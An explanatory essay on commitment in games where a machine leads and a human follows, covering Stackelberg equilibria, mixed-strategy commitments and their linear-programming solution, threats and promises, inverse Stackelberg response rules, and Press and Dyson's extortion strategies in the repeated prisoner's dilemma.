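# Strategic unpredictability and commitment in games between a human and a machine that moves first

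## What does it mean for a machine to move first and commit?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. One of its better-known findings is that a player who commits to an action first, and lets the other side see it, may end up better off than one who keeps every option open, because the other side must then treat that action as fixed and choose around it. Economists and strategists developed the idea to study haggling, strikes and nuclear deterrence. It applies equally when a computer program moves first and a person responds. Programmers decide what the program will do before the person acts, and sometimes the person can inspect the program.

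How much moving first and committing helps the machine depends partly on how well it can predict the person's response. In *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, the political economist Mehmet Ismail (2022) uses the term Strategic Unpredictability for the assumption that the machine cannot perfectly predict the human's strategy. He uses it as one premise of a theorem about superhuman machines. A few definitions and a small game show what the assumption does and does not rule out.

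### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A game in this sense has players, a list of actions for each, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A person's payoff represents how much they value the outcome, while a program's is the quantity its designers built it to maximise. One side's gain need not be the other's loss. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "winning" means gaining by one's own values, not relative to the adversary.

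In the game below, the machine picks U or D and the human picks L or R. The first number in each cell is the machine's payoff and the second is the human's.

| | Human plays L | Human plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine plays U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Machine plays D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. The human's best response to U is L, which gives the human 1 instead of 0, and the best response to D is R. The machine's best response is always U, which gives it 2 instead of 1 if the human plays L, and 4 instead of 3 if the human plays R. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is U with L. If both players choose at the same time, the machine plays U, and the human works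 this out and plays L, so the machine gets 2 and the human gets 1.

Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, and its expected payoff is the average over the random draws. If the human tosses a fair coin between L and R, the human's expected payoff is 0.5 whether the machine plays U or D. No other odds guarantee as much, because the machine could push the human's expected payoff below 0.5 by playing D when L is more likely or U when R is more likely. The human's security level, the highest expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does, is therefore 0.5. The machine's security level is 2, which it can guarantee by playing U.

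Now let the machine bind itself to D before the human chooses, and let the human see this. R pays the human 1 and L pays 0, so the human answers R, and the payoffs are 3 and 1. The machine has gained a full point by tying itself to the action that was worse for it in every column. The human gets 1 either way, so this particular commitment costs the human nothing. (That is a feature of these numbers. Other games are less kind.)

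The leader chooses a strategy first, and the follower acts second. A commitment is a strategy that the leader can no longer change and that the follower knows before acting. When the leader picks its best commitment, expecting the follower to best-respond, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the machine can commit to playing U and D with fixed probabilities, it can get a payoff of more than 3.

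D with R is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because once the human has settled on R, the machine would do better to switch to U, which gives it 4 and the human 0. The gain from commitment depends entirely on the machine being unable to switch.

The order of moves also changes what counts as a strategy for the human. A follower who sees the machine's choice needs a response rule, which specifies a reply to each choice the machine might make. Suppose the human's rule is "L, whatever the machine does". If the machine expects this, it plays U, because it gets 2 from U and only 1 from D. The human then gets 1 and has no reason to change the rule, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. The rule is rather odd, though, because after D it has the human take 0 when 1 is available. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium, from 1965, excludes such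 plans by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. It can be found by working backward. The human would play L after U and R after D, so the machine chooses D.

Still, the excluded plan deserves some attention. A human who could make "L, whatever happens" believable would hold the machine to 2.

### What makes a commitment bind

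Chicken is the usual illustration. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 0 if both swerve and −1,000 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. There are two equilibria without randomness, and in each of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability one in a thousand. The payoffs don't determine which driver swerves.

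A teaching text, *Strategic moves and commitment*, describes a driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. That driver can now only go straight, so the other driver's best response is to swerve. According to the text, the move works only if the other driver can observe it and it is irreversible. A driver who throws the wheel away unseen risks a crash without giving the other a reason to swerve, and a driver with a spare wheel under the seat can still steer, so has not committed to going straight.

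Schelling had already set out these conditions, and added that the other side must understand what it sees. He describes the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" and gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying "not a dollar more" achieves little, because the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who understands this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

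The example is useful mostly because it shows how a commitment can fail. The seller may pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, in which case the commitment was not irreversible. The seller may never hear of the bet. If the two bargain by letter, each may commit before the other's letter arrives, and then both hold positions that rule out a sale. The other side must also understand the commitment, since a threat of mutual destruction does not deter an adversary who cannot comprehend it.

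Commitments also vary in strength. Schelling treats a firm commitment as an enormous penalty that a player attaches to every other course of action, and then asks what happens when the penalty is finite. In the table above, the machine gets exactly 1 more from U than from D whichever column the human chooses, so only a fine of more than 1 on playing U would keep it at D. With a fine of 0.5, the machine would still switch to U, the human would foresee the switch and play L, and the machine would end up with 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets with no commitment.

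In Chicken, the committed driver would want to go straight anyway once the other has decided to swerve, so throwing the wheel away settles which of two existing equilibria will occur. In the table, D is never the machine's best reply, and committing to it produces an outcome that isn't part of any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Because the machine always has a reason to break this commitment, the human has more reason than in Chicken to check that it can't.

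### Threats, promises and announcements

A player who binds themselves to D, or throws away a steering wheel, makes an unconditional commitment, because they will take the same action whatever the other player does. A threat or a promise instead commits a player to a particular response to the other's action. Schelling describes an ordinary commitment as a way of gaining the first move, and a threat as a commitment to a strategy for the second move. A threat is distinctive because the player pledges to do something they would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. Telling a trespasser that one will shoot is a threat, but telling him that one will call the police is only a warning in Schelling's terms, because one would want to call them anyway.

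A promise has the same structure as a threat, with a reward in place of the penalty, and the two are often needed together. Schelling imagines a robber with a gun and six bullets holding up twenty men. They could overwhelm him if they were willing to lose six men. They could also disarm him without losing anyone if they could visibly commit to both a threat to rush him and a promise to spare his life once they had him. Neither the threat nor the promise works if the robber can show that he could not believe the promise, or if he understands only a foreign language.

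Announcing a move does not by itself commit a player to it. *Strategic moves and commitment* gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. After bad service, the customer's payoff is −1 from complaining and 1 from staying silent, so the company expects silence. The company's payoff is then 2 from bad service and 1 from good service, so it gives bad service whether or not the customer has made the threat.

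The machine in the table is in a worse position than the customer if it can only announce D. If the human believed the announcement and played R, the machine would switch to U, getting 4 and leaving the human with 0. A human who expects this ignores the announcement and plays L. The human also plays L against an honest machine that will stick to D but cannot prove it, so that machine gets 1, when playing U would have given it 2.

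### When software can lead

Schelling observes that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent with instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see both the instructions and their inflexibility. A program is close to such an agent. Its programmers finish it before play begins, it doesn't tire or lose its nerve, and it can follow its code even when doing so has become unprofitable.

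A machine can also be easier to inspect than any human delegate. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, the first draft of his paper, Ismail (2022) lets the human read the machine's source code and copy its strategy, but not alter the code or the machine's computing power. The later version no longer mentions source code and has the human take the machine's strategy as given at every point of every game, much as a chess player might consult an engine during play. Ismail does not use the words "leader" and "follower", but a human with this access is a follower, and the machine is the leader whether or not its designers intended it to be.

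Copying matters because reading a machine's code may not be enough to understand its strategy. Many modern AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers from which nobody can read off a strategy, so a human could have complete access to such a system and still fail Schelling's condition of understanding. A human with a copy can partly overcome this by running it against L and R and observing what it does. If the machine plays a mixed strategy, enough runs will reveal the odds, but not the draw it will make in the real game.

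But ordinary software often fails these conditions. If the program runs on its owner's servers, the human may see what it does but not what it would have done otherwise. The human may also face a different version from the one they studied. And if the owner can update the program after the human has chosen R, a program that plays D is only an announcement, because the owner gains a point by replacing it with one that plays U. The owner is like the third party to the house buyer's bet, who can undo the commitment if someone makes it worthwhile, so the human needs to know about the owner more than about the code.

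Ismail allows his machine to update its solution as a game proceeds. This is compatible with commitment if the updating rule is itself part of the fixed program, because a strategy in game theory already covers every situation that might arise. A human who wants to best-respond must then know that rule, not just the machine's next move.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

People use the word for at least three situations, and a committed machine fares quite differently in each.

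The human may choose at random with known odds, like the coin-tosser above. No one can predict which action will come up, but the machine can calculate its average payoff exactly. Randomising protects a player who has to choose without knowing what the other will do. It does not help a follower who has already seen D, because R yields 1 for certain and any chance of L lowers the follower's average payoff.

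In a different situation, the human has a definite response rule but the machine doesn't know it. The human may care about things that the table leaves out, may misread the commitment, or may belong to a population in which people answer D in different ways. The machine then has to weigh the 3 it gets if the human answers D with R against the 1 it gets if the human answers with L, and D is a bad choice if the probability it assigns to L is high enough.

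A human follower can also adopt a policy of refusal, which means not best-responding to certain commitments, at some loss to themselves, so that the machine does not gain by making them. A human who answers D with L gets 0 instead of 1 and reduces the machine's payoff from 3 to 1. A machine that predicts this response will play U. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist, called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". In his definition, preserved in a Hudson Institute collection of his sayings, a player can gain from acting irrationally or merely from being expected to. Schelling's example is a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

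Refusal works only if the machine predicts it, so it seems wrong to call it unpredictable, though people do. Schelling remarks that obstinacy has to show before the other side commits. A human who decides on L only after the machine has fixed D loses a point and, in a game played once, has no influence on what the machine does.

Ismail's assumption is closest to the unknown response rule. In Ismail's formal statement, the machine holds a prediction of the human's strategy. Strategic Unpredictability holds if the human is free to choose a different strategy in any game that offers at least two pure strategies (strategies without randomness). The prediction may be a mixed strategy, so a human who tosses a coin whose odds the machine knows counts as predicted. But the definition doesn't address which strategy the human will want to choose. In the table, a human who has seen D is free to play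 L, but a machine that knows the payoffs can still expect R if it has reason to think the human prefers 1 to 0. It doesn't need a model of the human's brain to do this.

The draft goes further and says that the human "can never be coerced" into a course of action that the machine assumes, and the later version keeps a similar sentence. This offers less protection against commitment than it seems to, because commitment doesn't work by coercion. Schelling stresses that the first player has no direct control over the second, who still decides the outcome. The seller of the house could refuse $16,000, and the driver facing a car without a steering wheel could drive straight on.

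## How much does the leader gain, and what does it cost the follower?

In the small game with U and D, simultaneous play gives the machine 2, and a visible, irreversible commitment to D gives it 3. The machine can get more than 3 by committing to a probability q of playing D instead of to a single action. The human learns q, but not which action will be drawn, and then chooses L or R. L gives the human 1 when the machine plays U, so it is worth 1 − q on average. R gives the human 1 when the machine plays D, so it is worth q on average. The human therefore chooses L if q is below 1/2 and R if q is above it.

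The machine's average payoff is 2 − q if the human answers L and 4 − q if the human answers R. Increasing q, the probability of D, slightly lowers the machine's payoff, but moving q past 1/2 switches the human's answer from L to R, which raises the payoff by 2.

| Probability of D | Human's answer | Machine's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 | L | 1.75 | 0.75 |
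| 0.49 | L | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.51 | R | 3.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.75 | R | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | R | 3 | 1 |

The machine does best when it plays D slightly more than half the time. With D at 50.1 per cent it gets 3.499, and its designers can bring this as close to 3.5 as they like by moving the probability of D closer to 50 per cent. The human's payoff then falls towards 0.5, the human's security level. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyses the same table with 1 subtracted from each of the leader's payoffs, and gets 2.5 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower.

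So this commitment, unlike the plain commitment to D, does cost the human something, about half a point.

Mixing beats D because, after D, the human prefers R to L by a full point, and any margin would be enough to make the human choose R. The machine can therefore play U, the action it does better with, almost half the time and still get R. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives a general version of this result. Except in games with certain ties, if a leader's best commitment is a single action, then that action and the follower's answer form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. D and R do not, so D could not have been the machine's best commitment.

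The machine has to hide its random draw until the human has chosen. Conitzer points out that committing to a distribution is different from randomising over which action to commit to. Suppose the machine tosses a fair coin, binds itself to U or D accordingly, and shows the human the result. The human answers U with L and D with R, and gets 1 every time. The machine gets 2 from U and 3 from D, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by always committing to D. Software may fail to hide the draw, because programs often generate "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value called a seed. A human who can read the code and the seed can compute the draw. Against that human, the machine can effectively commit only to U or D, so the most it can get is 3.

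### What happens at exactly one half

If q is exactly 1/2, L and R both give the human 0.5, so either is a best response, but the machine gets 3.5 if the human plays R and only 1.5 if the human plays L. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, so the human plays R and the machine gets 3.5. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader, so the human plays L. The machine then has no best commitment in this game, because its payoff rises as q falls towards 1/2 but drops to 1.5 at 1/2 itself.

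It sounds generous to assume that an indifferent human will do the machine a favour, and nothing in the definition of a best response supports it. But the machine doesn't need the favour. By moving q slightly above 1/2 it makes R strictly better for the human, at a cost as small as it likes. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, settled the question with this kind of argument, and 3.5 is best read as shorthand for "anything short of 3.5". (The argument does assume a human who acts on tiny differences. At 51 per cent, a careless L costs the human 0.02 and the machine 2.)

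In some games, a small shift in the odds cannot break the tie. Suppose one number in the table changes, so that L gives the human 1 after D as well as after U. R now equals L after D and is worse after U, so no odds make R strictly better. If the human answers D with R, the machine can play D and get 3. If the human answers D with L, the machine should play U and get 2. Depending on how the human breaks the tie, the machine can get anything from 2 to 3 in equilibrium. The same problem arises when two answers give the human equal payoffs whatever the machine does.

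Such games, which theorists call degenerate, depend on exact coincidences among the payoffs. If R gave the human 1.01 after D instead of 1, the machine could induce the human to play R by playing D slightly more than 99 per cent of the time, and would get about 3.01. If R gave the human 0.99, the human would never play it, and the machine would get 2.

### One linear program for each answer

A sketch is enough to find the best odds when each side has two actions. The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method in 2006. It divides the problem according to the human's answer. For each human action b, it finds the highest payoff the machine can get from a mixed strategy to which b is a best response. Write p(a) for the probability of the machine's action a, m(a, b) for the machine's payoff when the actions are a and b, and h(a, b) for the human's. The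 problem for a given b is then:

- Maximise Σₐ p(a) · m(a, b)
- subject to Σₐ p(a) · h(a, b) ≥ Σₐ p(a) · h(a, b′) for every other human action b′,
- with Σₐ p(a) = 1 and p(a) ≥ 0 for every a.

This is a linear program, in which the quantity to maximise and all the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves it quickly. The inequality with b′ restricts the machine to odds at which b is at least as good for the human as any other action. The machine solves one program for each b and picks the solution that gives it the highest payoff.

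In the U-and-D game there are two programs, and q is the only unknown in each:

- For L, maximise 2(1 − q) + q, which is 2 − q, subject to 1 − q ≥ q. The constraint allows any q up to 1/2, and the best is q = 0, with a payoff of 2.
- For R, maximise 4(1 − q) + 3q, which is 4 − q, subject to q ≥ 1 − q. The constraint allows any q from 1/2 upward, and the best is q = 1/2, with a payoff of 3.5.

The machine takes the 3.5. The method builds in the strong tie-breaking convention because its constraints use "at least" rather than "more than". Some of the programs may have no solution, because some actions may never be a best response to any commitment. At least one program has a solution, because every commitment has a best response.

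Conitzer and Sandholm's method needs just one linear program for each human action. Trying out odds on a grid would take far more computation, because a machine with ten actions and probabilities in whole percentages has over four trillion mixed strategies to test. Even then, the search would usually find only an approximation. Conitzer contrasts the method with Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all two-player games. So computing how to lead may be easier than computing how to play simultaneously, at least with two players. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that the three-player problem is NP-hard, as Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024) recount in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*. Computer scientists take NP-hardness as strong evidence that no fast general method exists.

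These programs use no facts about the human except the payoffs h(a, b). Those may be difficult to get right, but if they are correct and the human best-responds, the machine needs no further information about how the human thinks.

### Why leading does not hurt a machine that can randomise

In the U-and-D game, the leader gets 3.5, compared with 2 in simultaneous play. In Chicken, the machine gets 1 by committing to go straight, which equals its payoff in the best of the three simultaneous equilibria and exceeds its payoff in the other two. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader can always get at least as much as in simultaneous play, subject to a qualification about ties.

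Their theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions in which the leader can commit to any odds and the follower learns those odds and best-responds. In a non-degenerate game, the leader has exactly one equilibrium payoff, and it is at least as high as the leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a degenerate game, the leader's possible payoffs form an interval. The bottom of the interval is at least as high as the leader's worst Nash payoff, and the top is at least as high as its best. If the follower breaks ties against the leader, the leader can therefore earn less than it would in some Nash equilibria, though not less than in all of them.

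Suppose the machine commits to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the human's equilibrium strategy is a single action, that action is still a best response, and the machine can expect its equilibrium payoff. If the human's strategy mixes several actions, the human must be indifferent between them. The machine's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives it that payoff or more. In a non-degenerate game, any action that is ever a best response is strictly best against some machine strategy. By mixing in a little of that strategy, the machine can make the human strictly prefer an action that gives the machine at least its equilibrium payoff. The machine can thus match its equilibrium payoff to within any margin, and it can still look for a commitment that gives it more.

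The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at known odds and privately recommends to each player their own half, with the odds set so that neither player gains by disobeying. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives an easy proof. It merges the separate linear programs into one, which chooses probabilities for pairs of actions and requires only that the follower be willing to obey. A correlated equilibrium must also leave the leader willing to obey. A committed leader has no choice about obeying, so it can pick from a larger set of arrangements, and its best option can't be worse. In a two-player game it doesn't need the mediator either, since it can commit to the odds over its own actions that accompany whichever recommendation to the follower gives the leader the highest expected payoff.

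All of this depends on the machine being able to randomise. In matching pennies, the machine and the human each show heads or tails. The machine wins 1 from the human if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. In simultaneous play both choose at random with equal odds, and each gets 0 on average. A machine that must commit to a single action, such as a deterministic program that the human can read, loses 1 every time, because the human sees its choice and shows the opposite. It would do better if the human couldn't read it. If the machine instead commits to heads with probability 0.6, the human always shows tails, and the machine loses 0.2 on average. Only committing to equal odds gives it an average of 0.

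Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so a follower who best-responds also minimizes the leader's payoff. The leader's best commitment is therefore the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, known as the leader's security level. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that this is also the lowest payoff the follower can hold the leader to, and every Nash equilibrium gives the leader the same payoff. Moving first therefore gives the leader no advantage in a zero-sum game, but does no harm if the leader can commit to a mixed strategy.

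Von Neumann used this order of moves to explain what rational play means. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* recounts how he and Oskar Morgenstern imagined an auxiliary game in which one player picks a mixed strategy and the other then picks theirs, knowing the probabilities but not which action was drawn. They also considered the game with the order reversed. In zero-sum games, both versions have the same value.

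The equality between leading and simultaneous play extends slightly beyond zero-sum games. According to the same paper, it holds in all "weakly unilaterally competitive" games, where a player who gains by changing their own action never helps the other player. The U-and-D game is not in this class, because when the machine has played D and the human switches from L to R, the human gains 1 and the machine gains 2. The machine exploits this shared interest. It does better when the human plays R, whatever it has played itself, so it sets its odds to make R just barely worthwhile for the human.

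### The human's floor

A human who knows the odds and best-responds to them cannot end up below their security level, whatever unconditional commitment the machine makes. The human always has a strategy that guarantees the security level against anything the machine does, and a best response to the machine's fixed strategy does at least as well. In the U-and-D game the fair coin guarantees 0.5, so the machine can push the human's payoff down towards 0.5 but not below it.

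The argument holds only if the machine's action doesn't depend on the human's, so it fails for a machine that can commit to punishing one answer and rewarding another. It also requires that the human know the odds or play safe. A human who wrongly believes the machine has committed to D, and plays R when the machine plays U, gets 0.

The security level can be much lower than the human's payoff in simultaneous play. In Chicken it is −1, which a driver can guarantee by swerving, and the follower gets the same payoff when the leader commits to going straight. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each expects −0.001. The human who follows is therefore nearly a full point worse off than in that equilibrium, but no worse off than in the one where they swerve. In the U-and-D game the loss is clearer, because the human's 0.5 is less than they would get in the only equilibrium.

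The machine chooses its odds to maximize its own payoff. By the minimax theorem, a leader could always choose odds that hold the follower to exactly the security level, but often it would gain nothing by doing so. In the U-and-D game, the human ends up at that level because the human's best answer is worth least exactly where L and R tie, and the machine gets the most by stopping as close to the tie as it can.

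### A game in which both gain

Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. An airline has lost two identical pieces of luggage and asks each owner to name a whole-dollar value from $2 to $100. If they name the same figure, each gets that amount. Otherwise the airline treats the lower figure as the true value. It pays that amount plus $2 to the owner who named it, and that amount minus $2 to the other.

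Suppose the machine and the human are the two travellers. If they choose at the same time, both would like to claim high amounts, but each gains by claiming just less than the other. The best reply to $100 is $99, the best reply to $99 is $98, and so on down to $2. In the only Nash equilibrium, both claim $2. Each could guarantee $2 whatever the other did, so the human gets only the security level even when neither player commits first.

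If the machine commits to claiming $100, the human claims $99 and gets $101, while the machine gets $97. Being undercut costs the machine very little, because the human has no reason to go lower once the machine can't respond. Both players are better off by about $95 or more.

As in the U-and-D game, the machine can improve on this by mixing. The linear programs give a strategy that claims 100, 99 and 97 with probability one third each, or very slightly more weight on 100 to break a tie. The human still answers 99. The machine then averages (97 + 99 + 99)/3, about $98.33, and the human averages the same amount, (101 + 99 + 95)/3. The human gets a few dollars less than under the plain commitment to 100, but still over $96 more than in simultaneous play. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* also finds that leader and follower receive equal payoffs here,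 and that the leader's strategy is close to what people do in experiments on the game, where they tend not to claim $2 even though nobody has committed to a claim.

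## What can a machine force by announcing how it will answer the human?

So far the machine has committed in advance to fixed odds, whatever the human did. It can gain more by committing to a reply for each human choice. Suppose the machine announces a response rule, sees whether the human plays L or R, and then acts as the rule prescribes. The machine is still the leader because it settles its strategy first, even though it now acts last.

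In the U-and-D game, a good rule for the machine is to answer L with D, and to answer R with U 99 per cent of the time and D otherwise. The human then gets 0 from L and 0.01 on average from R, so the human plays R and the machine averages 3.99. By making D rarer after R, the machine's designers can bring the payoffs as close as they like to 4 for the machine and 0 for the human. The best unconditional commitment gave the machine about 3.5 and the human about 0.5.

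The rule combines a threat with a promise. Answering L with D is a threat, because D gives the machine only 1 when U would give it 2. Occasionally answering R with D is a promise, and the machine gets one point less each time it keeps it. With the threat alone, the human would get 0 from either action and would have no reason to pick R. The promise adds a 1 per cent chance of a point, which is enough to make R the better choice.

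Without the announced rule, the machine would gain nothing by acting last. Its best reply to either move is U, which gives it 2 instead of 1 against L and 4 instead of 3 against R. The human would foresee this and play L, so the machine would get 2, as in simultaneous play. The whole gain, from 2 to nearly 4, therefore comes from committing to replies that the machine would not choose after seeing the human's move.

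### Why a coin no longer protects the human

When the machine had to act without seeing the human's move, a fair coin guaranteed the human 0.5. Now the machine sees how the coin landed. If it came up L the machine plays D, and if it came up R the machine can play U, and the human gets 0 both times. Other odds only average the same two zeros. The human's security level has dropped from 0.5 to 0, although the payoffs in the table are the same as before. (It would stay at 0.5 if the machine learned the human's odds but had to reply before the coin landed.)

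In matching pennies the human suffers a similar loss without any threat. The machine wins if the coins match, so it copies the human's coin. The human then loses 1 every time instead of breaking even on average. The machine doesn't need to commit to copying, because in a zero-sum game the reply that hurts the human most is also the best one for the machine.

### What a response rule can force in general

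In such a game, each human action has a machine reply that is worst for the human. The human's security level is the best of these worst cases, which is the most the human can guarantee. Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, proved that a leader who announces a response rule can bring about exactly those outcomes that give the follower at least this security level.

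No rule can push the follower below its security level, because the follower can always take the safest action. To bring about a particular outcome, the leader commits to the reply that produces it if the follower plays the required action, and to the reply most damaging to the follower after any other action. A follower who deviates then gets at most the security level, so complying is a best response if it gives the follower at least that much. The leader only has to pick its favourite among the outcomes that meet this condition.

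If the plan gives the human exactly the security level, the leader may again have to offer slightly more to break the tie. In the U-and-D game, U with R gives the human exactly 0, and the 1 per cent chance of D breaks the tie.

Averboukh also showed that a leader never does worse with a response rule than with an unconditional commitment. In his example, each player picks a number between −1 and 1. The leader's payoff is its own number minus the follower's, and the follower's payoff is the sum of the two. A follower facing a fixed number always picks 1, so the leader does best by also picking 1, which gives the leader 0 and the follower 2. If the leader instead promises to answer −1 with 1 and anything else with −1, the follower gets 0 by picking −1 and can't get more by picking another number. The leader gets 2 if the follower picks −1.

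Games of this kind are called reverse, or inverse, Stackelberg games. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) defines them as games in which the leader announces a policy that depends on the follower's response, whereas an ordinary Stackelberg leader announces a single action. Much of the theory comes from control engineering. According to *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026), researchers in the 1980s first chose the behaviour they wanted from the follower and then looked for a rule that would produce it. They proved that the rule can often be affine, meaning that the leader's reply is a straight-line function of the follower's action.

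A follower's mistake hurts both players less under a straight-line rule than under an all-or-nothing punishment. In Averboukh's game, the leader could use a straight-line rule by answering each number with its negative. If the follower picks −0.9 by mistake, the all-or-nothing rule requires the leader to answer −1, so the leader gets −0.1 and the follower gets −1.9. Under the straight-line rule, the leader answers 0.9 and gets 1.8, and the follower gets 0. But the follower gets 0 from every number under this rule, and so needs another reason to pick a low one.

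### Why the human might not believe the threat

If the human in the U-and-D game ignores the announcement and plays L, the rule requires the machine to play D, which gives the machine 1 and the human 0. U would give the machine 2 and the human 1, so both would gain a point if the machine dropped its threat. A human who expects the machine to drop it has good reason to play L.

Once a threat has failed, Schelling writes, the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry it out, and both parties have an interest in undoing it. If a threat works, the threatener never has to carry it out and so loses nothing. A threat therefore can't be too large unless its size makes it hard to believe. It also doesn't have to hurt the target more than the threatener. In the U-and-D game, both sides lose one point if D follows L, and the threat still works if the human believes it.

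Schelling's main advice is to leave as little room for judgement as possible. If the threatener has to decide whether the other side has crossed a line, both will want to conclude that it hasn't. The threat should therefore depend on a visible act and name a definite penalty. A program can easily do this, at least in a game where L and R are unmistakable. Schelling also suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. A donor who threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds is hard to believe, but one who cuts aid slightly after each small misuse can show early, and with little loss, that the threat is real.

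Another remedy is to let somebody else reply. In one of Schelling's games, the player who moves second gets only 1, because the other player can count on him to give in. If he irrevocably hands the decision to an agent with different rewards, who will not give in, the other player backs down and the second player gets 5. Even if he must pay the agent's reward of 2 out of that, he keeps 3. Schelling also gives the example of using sadists to guard prisoners, since nobody doubts that they would carry out the punishment.

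A program can make the announced answer binding without a reward for carrying it out or a desire to hurt the human, as long as its owner can no longer change the program. Otherwise, a human who has played L can point out to the owner that U would be better for both of them, and the owner has no reason to refuse, except perhaps to protect a reputation in later games.

The machine can gain by breaking its promise, because after R it earns one point more each time it plays U when it should play D. A human who sees U cannot tell whether the promise was broken, since an honest machine also plays U 99 times in 100. To check, the human needs to inspect both the code and the source of the random numbers. Designers who expect some distrust might promise D more often. If the machine plays D after R 20 per cent of the time, it still averages 3.8, and the human's 0.2 is enough to make R worth choosing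 despite a fair amount of doubt.

### Extortion in a repeated game

In many interactions, both sides act at the same time, so the machine can respond to the human's move only in the next round, if the game repeats. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* how much a player can enforce this way with a very simple response rule.

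In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Now suppose the players repeat the game indefinitely and each cares about their average payoff per round.

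The machine's rule consists of four probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Previous round | Machine's payoff | Human's payoff | Probability that the machine cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | p₁ |
| Only the machine cooperated | 0 | 5 | p₂ |
| Only the human cooperated | 5 | 0 | p₃ |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | p₄ |

Press and Dyson used determinants to show that a machine can choose these four numbers to force a fixed relationship between the two long-run payoffs. They called such rules zero-determinant strategies. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof, which tracks the machine's chance of cooperating from one round to the next.

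If the machine has just cooperated, that chance goes from 1 to p₁ or p₂, a change of p₁ − 1 or p₂ − 1. If it has just defected, the chance goes from 0 to p₃ or p₄. These changes can't keep adding up in one direction, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Over a long game they must therefore average out to zero. Write v₁ to v₄ for the long-run shares of the four outcomes, in the order of the table. Then

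v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0.

The human's behaviour affects the shares, but nothing the human does can stop the sum from being zero.

The machine's designers can now choose the four probabilities so that each change equals the same weighted combination of that round's payoffs: α times the machine's payoff, plus β times the human's, plus a constant γ. When these combinations are averaged over the whole game, the payoffs in single rounds become the long-run payoffs, M for the machine and H for the human. The equation becomes

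αM + βH + γ = 0.

So the machine has imposed a straight-line relation between the two payoffs, and it has done so without knowing anything about the human's strategy.

For extortion, the designers choose the relation M − 1 = χ(H − 1). Each side gets 1 from mutual defection, so M − 1 and H − 1 are what they gain beyond that. The extortion factor χ is how many times larger the machine's gain must be. With a factor of 3, each change has to be proportional to the machine's payoff minus 1, less three times the human's payoff minus 1:

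- After both cooperated, this is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4.
- After only the machine cooperated, it is −1 − 3 × 4 = −13.
- After only the human cooperated, it is 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7.
- After both defected, it is 0.

Dividing these numbers by 26, or by any other number that is at least 13, gives changes that valid probabilities can produce. Using 26 gives Press and Dyson's example, p₁ = 1 − 4/26 = 11/13, p₂ = 1 − 13/26 = 1/2, p₃ = 7/26 and p₄ = 0. The machine usually cooperates after a round in which both players cooperated, half the time after only the human defected, sometimes after only the machine defected, and never after both defected.

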